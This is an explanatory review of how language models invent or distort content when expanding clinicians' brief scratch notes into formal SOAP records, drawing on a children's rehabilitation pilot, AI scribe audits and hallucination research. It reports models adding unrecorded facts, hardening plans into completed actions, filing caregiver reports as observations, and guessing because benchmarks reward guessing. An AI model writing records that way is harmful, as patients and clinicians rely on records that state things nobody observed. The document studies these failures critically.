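# Faithfulness Failures When Language Models Expand Brief Notes into Full Records

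## How brief notes become full records

A faithfulness failure is a statement in a written record that its source material does not support. People who work with patients, clients or cases jot down a few words during a meeting or just after it, and later turn those notes into a formal document that other people will rely on. They used to write the document themselves. Now they use large language models, programs that generate text by predicting likely next words, which has made faithfulness failures a practical problem. A model can write the document in fluent professional prose, but it can also add facts that nobody recorded or present a plan as something already done.

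Most research on the problem comes from health care, and most of it concerns AI scribes, products that draft clinical records, usually from a recorded consultation. Fewer studies start from brief notes. Much of what follows comes from KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario, Canada. Ten occupational therapists there, who help children with everyday tasks such as eating and dressing, tried two systems for three weeks each: Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose commercial assistant, and a small custom model.

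### Notes for one reader, records for many

The therapists call their brief notes scratch notes, which *Assessment of AI-Generated Pediatric Rehabilitation SOAP-Note Quality* (Amenyo, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes as quick, informal bullet points about the main parts of a session. Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025) interviewed 20 of the centre's clinicians for *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* and heard that scratch notes serve only to help the writer produce an accurate record afterwards. Clinicians rarely save them or look at them again. Some wrote full sentences, some used shorthand or symbols, and some wrote nothing and relied on memory. Therapists who saw families at the centre could often write during a session, but those who worked in classrooms full of children had at most a few cues when they sat down to do the paperwork.

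Hospital nurses also keep notes, on sheets they carry through a shift and call "paper brains". In *The Hidden Lives of Nurses' Cognitive Artifacts*, Blaz, Doig and colleagues (2016) studied these sheets by shadowing thirteen nurses on a cancer ward. The sheets reduce how much nurses have to remember. Some nurses drop the sheet into a locked shredding box as they leave, while others keep it for days or weeks before destroying it, in case they get the same patients again.

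A brief note depends on the memory of the person who wrote it. "Will throw cup at times" is enough for a therapist who was present for the conversation. Anyone else would have to ask who saw this, how often it happens and what sets it off. A language model also lacks these details, but it usually expands the note without requesting them.

The record has to be usable without that memory. According to Kupferschmidt and colleagues, professionals use it to coordinate care, and it may also come up in accreditation reviews, legal proceedings and claims for payment. In Ontario the progress note, the record of a visit, is the only document that the occupational therapists' regulator legally requires. DiMaio (2026) writes in *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* that billing and legal protection have become more important in recent decades and have made records longer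 and more complex. Therapists also need the record themselves once their memory of a visit fades. One therapist with around 60 families told the interviewers that the finished notes were how they remembered what they had done with whom.

### The SOAP layout

Many clinicians write their records as SOAP notes, a format with four headings: Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. The physician Larry Weed proposed the structure about half a century ago. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, gives the contents of each heading:

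- Subjective holds what the patient, or someone close to the patient, reports. It covers the main complaint, its history and the patient's background. The history opens with a line giving the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit.
- Objective holds vital signs, findings from a physical examination, laboratory results and images.
- Assessment holds the clinician's reasoning from that evidence to a diagnosis, or to a list of possible ones.
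- Plan holds further tests, with the reason for each, as well as treatment, referrals and advice.

The distinction between the first two headings matters most for faithfulness. Stomach pain that a patient reports is a symptom and belongs under Subjective. Tenderness that a clinician finds by pressing on the abdomen is a sign and belongs under Objective. Readers use the heading to judge how someone learned a fact, so even a correct sentence can mislead them if it is under the wrong heading.

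StatPearls also describes the structure as a checklist. This helps a clinician who is still with the patient, because an empty heading is a reminder to ask or examine. The reminder is less useful when a program fills in the form after the patient has gone home. It is then too late to take a missing temperature, so the field either stays empty or gets a value that nobody measured.

### Condensing, rewording and expanding

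Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, a paper on detecting errors in generated text, sort writing tasks by what happens to the information. Condensation shortens a text and keeps its core, as in a summary. Alignment restates a text without adding, omitting or altering anything, as in a paraphrase. Expansion adds significant detail and often makes the text longer; their examples include writing a story and answering a question at length. (They have a fourth group, continuation, for tasks such as dialogue and mathematical reasoning.)

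Someone who summarizes a text has all the necessary content on the page and mainly decides what to leave out. Expansion, by contrast, requires extra content from outside the source. That is fine for a story, where the reader wants invention, or for a long answer about how volcanoes work, where general knowledge can supply the extra content. Xu and colleagues accordingly treat "baseless information" as an error only in tasks that require strict adherence to the given text.

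Turning a scratch note into a record fits this scheme badly because the output is longer than the input, as in expansion, but the reader expects the fidelity of a paraphrase. Some of the added length is harmless, as when "F/U" becomes "follow-up", fragments become sentences, or headings appear. Any further length adds content, and general knowledge is a poor source for it. A model may have plenty of information about how children with motor difficulties usually manage lunch, but it has none about how this child managed lunch on Tuesday unless somebody wrote it down.

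It would be safer to write detailed notes and let the model only tidy them. The KidsAbility therapists mostly did this, but it didn't save them the time they had hoped. DiMaio found that with detailed input the model could only rephrase or rearrange, and that therapists saved time only when they typed sparse notes and let the model elaborate. In one coaching session, a therapist went from ten minutes of typing notes to one, and finished the whole record in about six and a half minutes. The evidence for these savings is thin. Therapists reported an average of 13.8 minutes per record with the custom model during the pilot and 7.6 after coaching, but the second average comes from only six records. When an observer timed 18 records, the model showed no detectable advantage over writing by hand, and by then the therapists had drifted back to detailed notes. One reason clinicians gave Kupferschmidt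 and colleagues for writing detailed notes was the fear that minimal input would lead to invented content.

I.e., the efficient way to use such a tool is also the way that leaves it the most to fill in.

### Faithful and true

Here, the source means everything the model had to write from, whether scratch notes, a transcript or an existing chart. A claim is one statement in the record that a reader can check on its own. A claim is unsupported if the source neither states it nor gives adequate grounds to infer it, and a record is faithful if it has no unsupported claims.

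Whether a claim is faithful to the notes does not depend on whether it is true. If a caregiver says that a child has practised a skill ten times and the therapist mistakenly writes "1-2 times", a record that repeats the note is faithful but false. A model might also add a reason for the next appointment that happens to be the one the therapist had in mind, which would be true even though the notes don't support it. A checker can test faithfulness by comparing the record with the notes, but testing truth requires someone who was there.

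The terms for these failures come from research on summarizing news. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. They called any part of a summary that the article did not support a hallucination, but exempted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the source. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article described him as a candidate. Extrinsic hallucinations add material that is not in the source, such as the first name "Nigel" that another system gave the politician Zac Goldsmith. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Those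 systems are obsolete and the rates are only of historical interest, but later work draws a similar distinction. Xu and colleagues, for instance, separate contradicting the input from adding baseless information to it.

In one of the 2020 examples, a system dated the London election to 2016, which was correct although the article never mentioned the year. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they agreed with the document and with background knowledge. That seems reasonable for news, since anyone can look up the year of an election. It also seems reasonable for a few additions to a clinical record, such as spelling out a standard abbreviation. But most of a record concerns what one person said or did in one room, so the same tolerance isn't justified there, because no background knowledge can show whether an addition is true.

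### A scratch note about a drinking cup

Amenyo and colleagues show a sample scratch note next to the record Copilot generated from it. An occupational therapist supporting a student at school asked for a SOAP note in bullet points, without identifying information.

According to the scratch note, the therapist consulted the school team and phoned the caregiver after the visit. The team reported that the student has difficulty drinking from a cup at school but not at home, sometimes throws the cup, and requests hand-over-hand support (an adult guiding the child's hands). The team was "looking to increase independence". The caregiver had bought a drinking cup and reported that the student drinks from it independently at home and had practised once or twice. The therapist observed the student at lunch in a PAL chair, a supportive classroom seat, and followed up with the family about using the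 cup to support mouth movements and drinking through a straw. The student would benefit from practice over the summer. The note ends with "OT to follow up with summer visit", where OT means the occupational therapist.

Most of Copilot's record is fair rewording. These are the places where it departs from the note:

| Scratch note | Copilot's record | Heading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summer visit, with no reason given | A visit "to assess progress and understand the differences" between home and school | Plan | Two purposes added |
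| The team is "looking to increase independence" | The team "is working on increasing" it | Subjective | An aim becomes an activity under way |
| The caregiver reports by telephone that the student drinks independently at home, "practiced 1-2 times" | The caregiver reports independent drinking; a separate bullet gives the practice, with no speaker | Objective | A report sits among observations |
| The school team reports difficulty at school | The student "demonstrates challenges" there | Assessment | A report reads like a finding |

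The clearest addition is the purpose of the summer visit, which is missing from the note. The therapist could equally have meant to try out the straw or show the family a technique. The added purpose may well be what the therapist had in mind, and a lenient checker might accept it as an inference because the note mentions a difference between home and school. It also suits the format, since a good Plan includes reasons. A colleague who takes over the case will see what looks like the therapist's own decision to investigate why the child behaves differently in the two places.

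The change from "looking to" to "is working on" is a smaller example of certainty hardening, which means writing something possible, planned or reported as if it were definite, done or observed. A reader of the record would assume the school already had some kind of programme in place.

StatPearls places information from someone close to the patient under Subjective, but Copilot put the caregiver's report under Objective, directly above what the therapist saw at lunch. One bullet keeps the words "Caregiver reports", so a careful reader can tell where that statement came from. The next bullet, about practice at home, has no such label, and Copilot left out the telephone call. Splitting the caregiver's statement in two also changes its meaning, because "Independently, practiced 1-2 times" describes a promising start, while "Drinks independently at home" on its own describes an established skill.

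Copilot did leave one large gap in the scratch note unfilled. Neither the note nor the record describes how the student handled the cup at lunch.

The researchers chose this single sample to illustrate the workflow, so it doesn't show how often such changes occur. Therapists in the pilot also edited Copilot's drafts before using them, so some of these lines might have been changed or cut. The study's clinicians later rated the edited versions for qualities such as clarity and completeness. The misfiling was not unusual, though. Amenyo and colleagues describe moving information between headings as a common editing task. One therapist complained to Kupferschmidt and colleagues that purely reported information came back as something the therapist had observed. DiMaio found the opposite mistake in the custom model, which sometimes put observations under Subjective.

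### When the source is a recording

KidsAbility worked from scratch notes because therapists often can't record in a classroom, much of what they say to a small child is meant to entertain the child, and they never say many of their observations aloud. DiMaio points out that most other research on generating clinical notes starts from a transcript of the visit. A transcript is usually much longer than the record, so an AI scribe mainly condenses.

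A scribe can still lack the information it needs for a particular heading. A half-hour telephone consultation may yield thousands of words but no physical examination, and an otherwise clear recording may be inaudible when the patient gives a name. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial scribes only the audio or transcript of each consultation. The resulting notes included the brand name of a chemotherapy drug in place of an inaudible name, and examination findings for telephone consultations. The scribes had no more information for those entries than Copilot had for the purpose of the summer visit.

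Evidence from scribes therefore applies to brief notes where it concerns gaps of this kind. Scribe error rates are harder to transfer, because a model working from a transcript has far more to mishear or leave out, while someone who was present has already picked out what mattered for a scratch note. A clinic that keeps its recordings can also listen to them again, but scratch notes have usually gone by the time anyone questions the record written from them.

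## Why models fill what the notes leave open

When Copilot expanded the scratch note about the drinking cup, it gave the summer visit a purpose that the therapist had not written down and nobody had asked for. Models add such details partly because of how developers train them and partly because of what users type, which matters more than one might expect.

### What records usually contain

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the instructions, the notes and what it has written so far, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. The probabilities come from training on a huge amount of text. Finished clinical records in that text usually contain an examination, a plan and some negatives, which are statements that a symptom or sign was absent.

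After the heading "Objective", a model is likely to write an observation whether or not the notes contain one. If the therapist wrote one down, the model is most likely to use that one. If not, the model is still likely to write one, with details typical of such records, and it will look the same on the page as an observation taken from the notes.

DiMaio and the other developers of KAUWbot, KidsAbility's custom model, built some early versions by continuing the training of a small Llama model on 25,164 old progress notes, without any scratch notes. This step, which they call domain-adaptive pre-training, was meant to teach the model the therapists' vocabulary. After further training on the actual task, these versions tended to add text that had no basis in the scratch note, frequently the sentence "All appropriate COVID-19 precautions taken." That sentence was common in the old notes, and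 DiMaio suggests that the model had learned to predict it often. The developers dropped these versions.

Common patterns can even override what the user has written. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there, because short distances and walking often appear together in ordinary text. The researchers wrote 500 everyday questions of this kind, each with a tempting answer that the question ruled out. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. In a companion test with pairs of similar scientists, models often chose the wrong person even though they correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts.

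Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical account, in which the odds of the tempting answer depend on how much more common its pattern was in training. The account assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result, so I put more weight on the tests. Those tests force a choice between two options, whereas a model expanding a note into a record can always write nothing. Still, a model should follow the common pattern more readily when filling a gap in a scratch note than it did in the car wash case, because nothing in the note opposes that pattern.

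"The model just continues the text" is a simplification, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that errors would arise in any model fitted to the distribution of real text, whether or not it works word by word. They compare writing a statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid, and derive a lower bound on a model's error rate:

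error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

The misjudgement rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and is normally small after the first stage of training. In the case of birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of correct to wrong answers is tiny. If the model has no information about a birthday, its misjudgement rate is near one half, and the bound puts its error rate near 100%.

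A child's temperature on a particular day is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. A model that imitates records closely will state temperatures about as often as records do, but if nobody wrote this one down, the model has no source for the right number. This doesn't make invention unavoidable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though it imitates human writing poorly.

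### Records that hold more than their notes

Developers who want a tool for one job often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Here, the natural pair is a scratch note and the record that the clinician wrote from it. But clinicians also write from memory, so the record can contain details that are missing from the note, and training treats those details as part of the right answer.

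Suppose a clinic has 100 pairs in which the scratch note contains nothing about whether the caregiver agreed with the plan. In 70 of them, the record includes "Caregiver agrees with plan" because the therapist was there and heard it. Training lowers a penalty called the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text in the record. If we treat adding the sentence as a single yes-or-no decision, and the model adds it with probability *q*, the average loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

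| Probability of adding the sentence (*q*) | Average loss when 70 of 100 records contain it | Average loss after someone deletes it from all 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 3.00 |

With the original records, the loss is lowest when *q* is 0.70. Training therefore pushes a cautious model towards adding the sentence to 70% of records whose notes give no grounds for it. If the software always takes the likelier option, it adds the sentence to all of them. All 70 therapists told the truth, but the model will also write the sentence after visits where the caregiver objected or wasn't there. If the sentence is deleted from the training records, the loss is lowest when *q* is zero, so training pushes the model towards leaving the sentence out.

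Researchers encountered this mismatch years ago in data-to-text generation, where a program writes prose from a table. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, found that the neural models of the time wrote fluent documents from database records but fell well short of human writers. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) supplied a cleaned version of their basketball corpus.

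*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) examines WikiBio, a collection of short biographies with matching tables, and reports that 62% of the biographies mention information that the table lacks. One table gives Michael Dahlquist's dates, birthplace and occupation (drummer). The biography adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which is correct, but no program could get it from the table. A program can learn from many such pairs that a drummer's biography names a band.

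Hospital data have the same fault. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) compared clinicians' summaries of hospital stays with the notes available for each patient, and found relatively few (under 2,000) in which every medical entity also appeared in the notes. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) observes that the unsupported sentences look normal and are unfaithful only relative to the data at hand.

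The best evidence that the mismatch causes invention comes from an experiment that removed it. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) paired 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital with one section of each patient's chart. Two final-stage medical students marked 286 places where a summary contradicted that section or went beyond it. Most weren't mistakes by the doctors, who had other sources. The researchers then removed or replaced those passages in a second copy of the data, fine-tuned Llama 2 on each copy, and had both resulting models summarize the same 20 unseen charts.

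The version trained on the original pairs produced 2.60 unsupported statements per summary, compared with 1.55 for the version trained on the cleaned pairs. Both left out about the same number of key facts, so the improvement didn't come from including less information. In one example, the first version wrote that the patient should increase the diabetes drug metformin to 1000 mg twice a day, a dose that appeared nowhere in the chart. The second wrote that the patient should continue the usual medications.

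Instead of fine-tuning GPT-4, the researchers put example pairs in its prompt. It produced 0.70 unsupported statements per summary with five original examples, 0.40 with five cleaned ones, and 0.45 with no examples. Over 20 summaries, these rates differ by a few statements, and the researchers call the effect of cleaning marginal.

Llama still made more than half as many unsupported statements after the pairs were cleaned, so the pairs were only part of the cause. The rates don't transfer to brief notes, since these models are old and were condensing about 550 words into about 110, but the direction of the effect probably does. A scratch note leaves out much more of what appears in the full record than a chart section leaves out of what appears in its summary, so real pairs of notes and records give a model more examples of unsupported details to learn from.

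### How KidsAbility trained its model

KidsAbility had plenty of finished records but few real pairs of scratch notes and records, because its therapists rarely keep their scratch notes. According to DiMaio, the developers gave a larger model, Llama 2 70B, examples from 45 real pairs that clinicians had supplied, and had it write a plausible scratch note for each old record. Three occupational therapists scored the results out of 5. The best method averaged 4.55 for realism, 4.15 for accuracy and 4.3 for keeping reports, goals and observations apart.

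Having the larger model write the scratch note from the record has one advantage for faithfulness. A fact that only the therapist's memory held will be missing from the note only if the larger model dropped it. But scratch notes are supposed to be short, so the larger model has to drop some facts, and KAUWbot then has to produce them without having seen them. Fuller synthetic notes would avoid this but would look less like what therapists jot down. None of the scoring criteria directly counted the facts lost from the notes.

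DiMaio thinks the synthetic notes tended to be too full. They were clearer and better structured than typical handwritten notes, which may have biased the model towards longer and more complete input. If so, KAUWbot had relatively little training on the kind of sparse notes that saved the most time. Therapists in the pilot reported that it only rarely added irrelevant or incorrect text. They also praised its Assessment and Plan sections, whereas some had been unhappy with the ones Copilot wrote from sparse notes. This praise is also a reason for some concern, because a model that writes a good Plan from a few words must be getting some of it from other children's records.

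Published accounts disagree about how the developers fine-tuned KAUWbot. Kupferschmidt and colleagues report that they used domain-adaptive pre-training and LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. DiMaio reports that the developers tried and rejected both methods, and that the piloted model was Llama 3 8B Instruct with all its parameters retrained. The abstract of the project's thesis, *Creation of a Custom Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*, also describes the model as "fully fine-tuned", and Amenyo and colleagues report that full fine-tuning gave better output. The developers' own account should settle the disagreement.

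The difference matters because the rejected versions invented more content. Pre-training on old records introduced the COVID-19 sentence. The LoRA versions were wordier and more prone to hallucination, and sometimes left placeholders such as "[GOAL]" in the text. Anyone who mistook KAUWbot for a LoRA model would attribute to it the faults of versions that therapists never used.

### Scores that favour an answer

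After the first stage of training, developers refine a model and compare it with others on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing, because a correct answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will rank above an otherwise identical model that sometimes says "I don't know." In their example, a model was asked for Kalai's birthday three times and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

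Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't test the argument by retraining a model under different scoring. Their argument is also about answering questions, but a scratch note contains no questions, and a model expanding one can omit a fact without having to say it is unknown. However, an empty heading in a template works much like an exam question, so I think guessing plausibly carries over.

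Scores for written text can have the same bias. Dhingra and colleagues wrote three possible biographies of Dahlquist to test BLEU, a common score that counts overlapping words with a human-written reference. One wrongly put him in the Grateful Dead and scored 0.79. Another stuck to the table, calling him a drummer from Seattle, and scored 0.73. The false version scored higher because its wording was closer to the reference, which also named a band. A developer who picks models by such a score could choose one that invents a band.

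Human ratings don't automatically fix this. The KidsAbility study rated records for being clear, complete, concise, relevant and organized. Amenyo and colleagues adapted these criteria from a longer instrument but left out its criterion for correctness. DiMaio reports average completeness scores of 1.94 out of 3 for records written by hand and 2.66 for edited Copilot records. Some of that gap may be real improvement, since therapists often gave the models detailed notes. But the rubric gives raters no reason to mark down a well-filled Plan because the scratch note lacked one. The ratings came after the pilot, so they didn't affect how either system behaved, but they would become a problem if someone used them to choose or train the next one.

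### Prompts with no instruction for gaps

The prompt behind Copilot's record of the drinking cup contains no instruction for headings that the notes don't cover. The model therefore falls back on its default behaviour, and everything described so far makes it more likely to fill in those headings.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, measured the effect of the missing instruction. He wrote five scenarios about immigration, studying abroad and software, each with a three-part question. The model received reference material covering one part, two parts or all three. In one scenario, the user asks whether migrants must pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether family members are covered. One version of the material covers the surcharge and family members but not whether healthcare is free after paying. That version doesn't support the conclusion that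 healthcare is free for everyone, though the conclusion is tempting.

Mohammadi ran each of 30 cases five times on two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model then judged every part of every answer. An addition counted as unsupported even if it was true or hedged. When the prompt only introduced the material, Claude made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama on 90%.

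Mohammadi then added an instruction to "answer only from the reference material" and to say when the material didn't cover something. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, but Llama became somewhat too cautious and withheld 7% of the answers that the material contained.

I find this the most informative result in this area because it separates what the models do by default from what they can do. One instruction suppressed most of the gap-filling, whatever habits the models had learned in training. They still made subtler changes, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "No".

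These rates depend partly on which model judged the answers. The first judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two models under test. When Mohammadi had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same answers, the rates without the instruction rose to 85% and 93%, and those with it rose to 2% and 9%. The instruction lowered the rates just as much under either judge. The stronger judge also found many more cases where a model answered a covered part and added something to it. With the instruction, the rates of such additions were 17% for Claude and 19% for Llama, compared with 2% and 8% under the first judge.

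The result shows that a prompt's treatment of gaps can matter a great deal for brief notes, but I wouldn't expect rates near zero. Mohammadi's user asks three explicit questions, so the model can check each one against the material. A therapist's note doesn't list what is missing, so to leave the right things out of the lunch observation, a model first has to detect that the therapist never described how the student handled the cup. It is also normal to answer a question with "the material does not cover this," but few of the records that models learned from contain such a line.

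### Missing context and length

If gaps cause invention, a model given less context should invent more. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) took context away more or less by accident in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. They had small models reword hospital notes, either whole or in chunks of about 150 words, because models tend to lose details in long texts. Gemini 2.5 then split a sample of the reworded notes into single facts and checked them against the originals. Precision is the share of facts in the reworded note that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's facts that the reworded note keeps.

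| Notes over 2,000 words | Precision | Recall | Facts per reworded note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole note | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 |
| Llama, in chunks | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 |
| Mistral, whole note | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 |
| Mistral, in chunks | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 |

Chunking preserved a lot more detail, especially for Llama, but made the average fact slightly less reliable. Because the notes also contained more facts, the number of unsupported facts increased. Multiplying the averages gives an increase from roughly 10 unsupported facts per long note with whole notes to 39 with chunks for Llama, and from roughly 8 to 16 for Mistral. Liu and colleagues found that in many of these cases the model had filled in something plausible when the relevant context was in another chunk.

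A chunk, like a scratch note, is a fragment of a longer story that the model can't see. But rewording 150 words of clinical text is easier than building four sections out of a few bullet points, so the modest loss of precision may understate what happens with brief notes. Chunking also changed the amount of detail along with the context, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing context, and the researchers describe this part of the work as exploratory. One of their observations applies directly to brief notes. Names and dates had been blanked out of the hospital notes to protect patients, and the models sometimes made up new ones.

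An obvious alternative explanation is length, because longer texts have more room for errors and a model that has made one error may build on it. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of length and missing context using models that describe pictures. On 500 photographs, the models mentioned objects that weren't there more often towards the end of a description. This could happen because errors accumulate, or because the model describes the real objects first and then runs out of them.

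So the researchers reduced what was left to describe. In one test they cropped each picture to about a third of its area, and in another they put two sentences describing the picture into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier in the response, and adding more description to the prompt made them appear earlier still. The length of the response so far can't explain that shift. Zheng and colleagues conclude that when a model has described everything it can recognize but is still expected to give a complete answer, it extrapolates from the context. The inventions also weren't random, since only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one response when the researchers gave five different prompts for the same picture.

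The study measured where inventions appeared, not how many there were, and its image models are now old. It is still a good analogy for brief notes. A scratch note is like the cropped picture, and the SOAP template requires a full-sized description. If the analogy holds, a long record written from detailed notes should carry less risk than a shorter one written from three words, and cutting the word count would help only to the extent that it let the model stop when the notes ran out.

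## How the errors are classified

Researchers have to decide what counts as an error, and how to group errors, before they can count how often models fill gaps. The main classification schemes come from tests of AI scribes, so they were designed for conversations rather than scratch notes. The choice of scheme matters for brief notes because some schemes have no class for two of the faults in the drinking cup record, where Copilot stated something uncertain as certain and recorded a caregiver's report as an observation.

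### Missing, added, wrong or misplaced

The usual starting point is a set of four classes from Hose, Handley and colleagues, in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*. They designed the system for health care in general and tried it on chatbot answers to patients' questions as well as on a scribe. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, used the four classes to compare two commercial scribes. Medical residents and researchers read aloud from scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. The residents then marked errors in the 44 resulting drafts, and reviewers sorted the errors as follows:

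- Omission means that the model leaves out key information. One draft described an ear examination without specifying which ear.
- Addition means that the model adds inappropriate or irrelevant information. One draft had a medicine helping with flare-ups that the patient hadn't mentioned.
- Wrong output means that the model gets something wrong, as when a draft linked a contrast agent to the wrong test.
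- Irrelevant or misplaced text is correct but doesn't suit the clinical context. One draft dwelt on steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit.

The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts. Hose and colleagues' own scribe test also covered 11 visits and found 66 errors, 83% of them omissions. These figures are identical to those for one of Biro's two products, so the two papers probably describe the same test and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

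The definitions are loose. Irrelevant information could be classified as either an addition or irrelevant text. An addition also has to be inappropriate or irrelevant, not just unsupported. The purpose that Copilot gave for the summer visit was neither inappropriate nor irrelevant, so a reviewer who followed the wording closely could decide not to mark it as an error.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tied their error classes more closely to the source. Two doctors checked each sentence in a note against the transcript and labelled it a hallucination if they found no evidence for it. They also marked an omission wherever a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript had no counterpart in the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

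The scheme divides hallucinations into four types. A fabrication is information with no evidence in the text, and a negation denies a clinically relevant fact. A causality error supplies a cause that nobody stated, and a contextual error mixes unrelated topics. The scheme sorts omissions only by subject, such as the current complaint or the patient's background.

Causality errors deserve attention because brief notes often list facts without connecting them. If a therapist jots down "tired" and "new classroom", a model expanding the notes into full sentences may well write "tired because of the new classroom".

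The doctors labelled 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote under 18 set-ups. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences. Of these hallucinations, 43% were fabrications, 30% negations, 17% contextual errors and 10% causality errors. They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from the prompts in the company's product.

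### The physician's memory as the standard

A hospital can also ask the person who was in the room. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis tried a scribe for two months and reviewed 356 drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. They answered four questions about each draft:

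| Class | What the physician looked for | Share of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | Information the physician would have included when writing without the AI | 18% |
| Hallucination | Inaccurate information that nobody discussed | 11.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | Inaccurate information that came from the real discussion, including statements credited to the wrong person | 9.3% |
| Bias | Anything included or left out that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable groups | 1.1% |

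The word "inaccurate" makes this partly a test of truth, so an invented detail that happens to be right doesn't count as an error. The advantage is that a physician can catch a false statement even when the transcript supports it, such as a dose the software misheard.

Both studies also graded errors by the harm they could do if left uncorrected. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. They found that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. Taylor and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 and 5 meant potentially serious or imminent harm. Nine of the 41 drafts with hallucinations reached that level, as did seven of the 64 with omissions.

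An invented statement seems more likely to be dangerous than a missing one. Omissions can still do more harm in total because there are so many of them. Asgari and colleagues counted 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

These grades depend on what the grader counts as harm. For example, Taylor's physicians gave a 0 to an error that added advice on substance abuse the clinician had never given. The error may well have posed no danger to the patient, but a lawyer reading the record after a complaint would probably rate it differently.

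### The audit by Fox and colleagues

Fox and colleagues built the most detailed of these schemes for their August 2026 audit of three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. They work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems. The measurements used none of Composo's commercial products, but the company stands to gain if buyers conclude that scribes need independent checking.

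The three scribes wrote notes from the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recorded British primary-care consultations with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 were scenarios that the researchers wrote. Scribe A produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

Claude Opus 5 then searched every note twelve times. Eleven of the searches each looked for one particular kind of error, and the last looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. For each of those, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately read the whole note and transcript, with instructions to refute the proposed error if they could defensibly do so. GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed, and 618 of the proposed errors remained.

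At least one of these findings appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The scribes had no patient record to consult, whereas a clinic's system might have supplied the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Without the findings about invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. The documentation traps that the researchers planted in 30 of their own scenarios didn't inflate the result. Of the notes from those scenarios, 18.3% had a finding, compared with 43.4% of the notes from the British recordings.

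The number of findings is less reliable than the number of affected notes, because an error that turned up in several searches counts several times. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing what the models had decided. One, who is also an author, upheld 20 of 21 findings, and the other, who was independent, upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 errors the models had rejected in their samples to be genuine. This suggests the models rejected many real errors, although it could also mean that clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected mistake. Either way, the 31.3% figure comes from a strict count.

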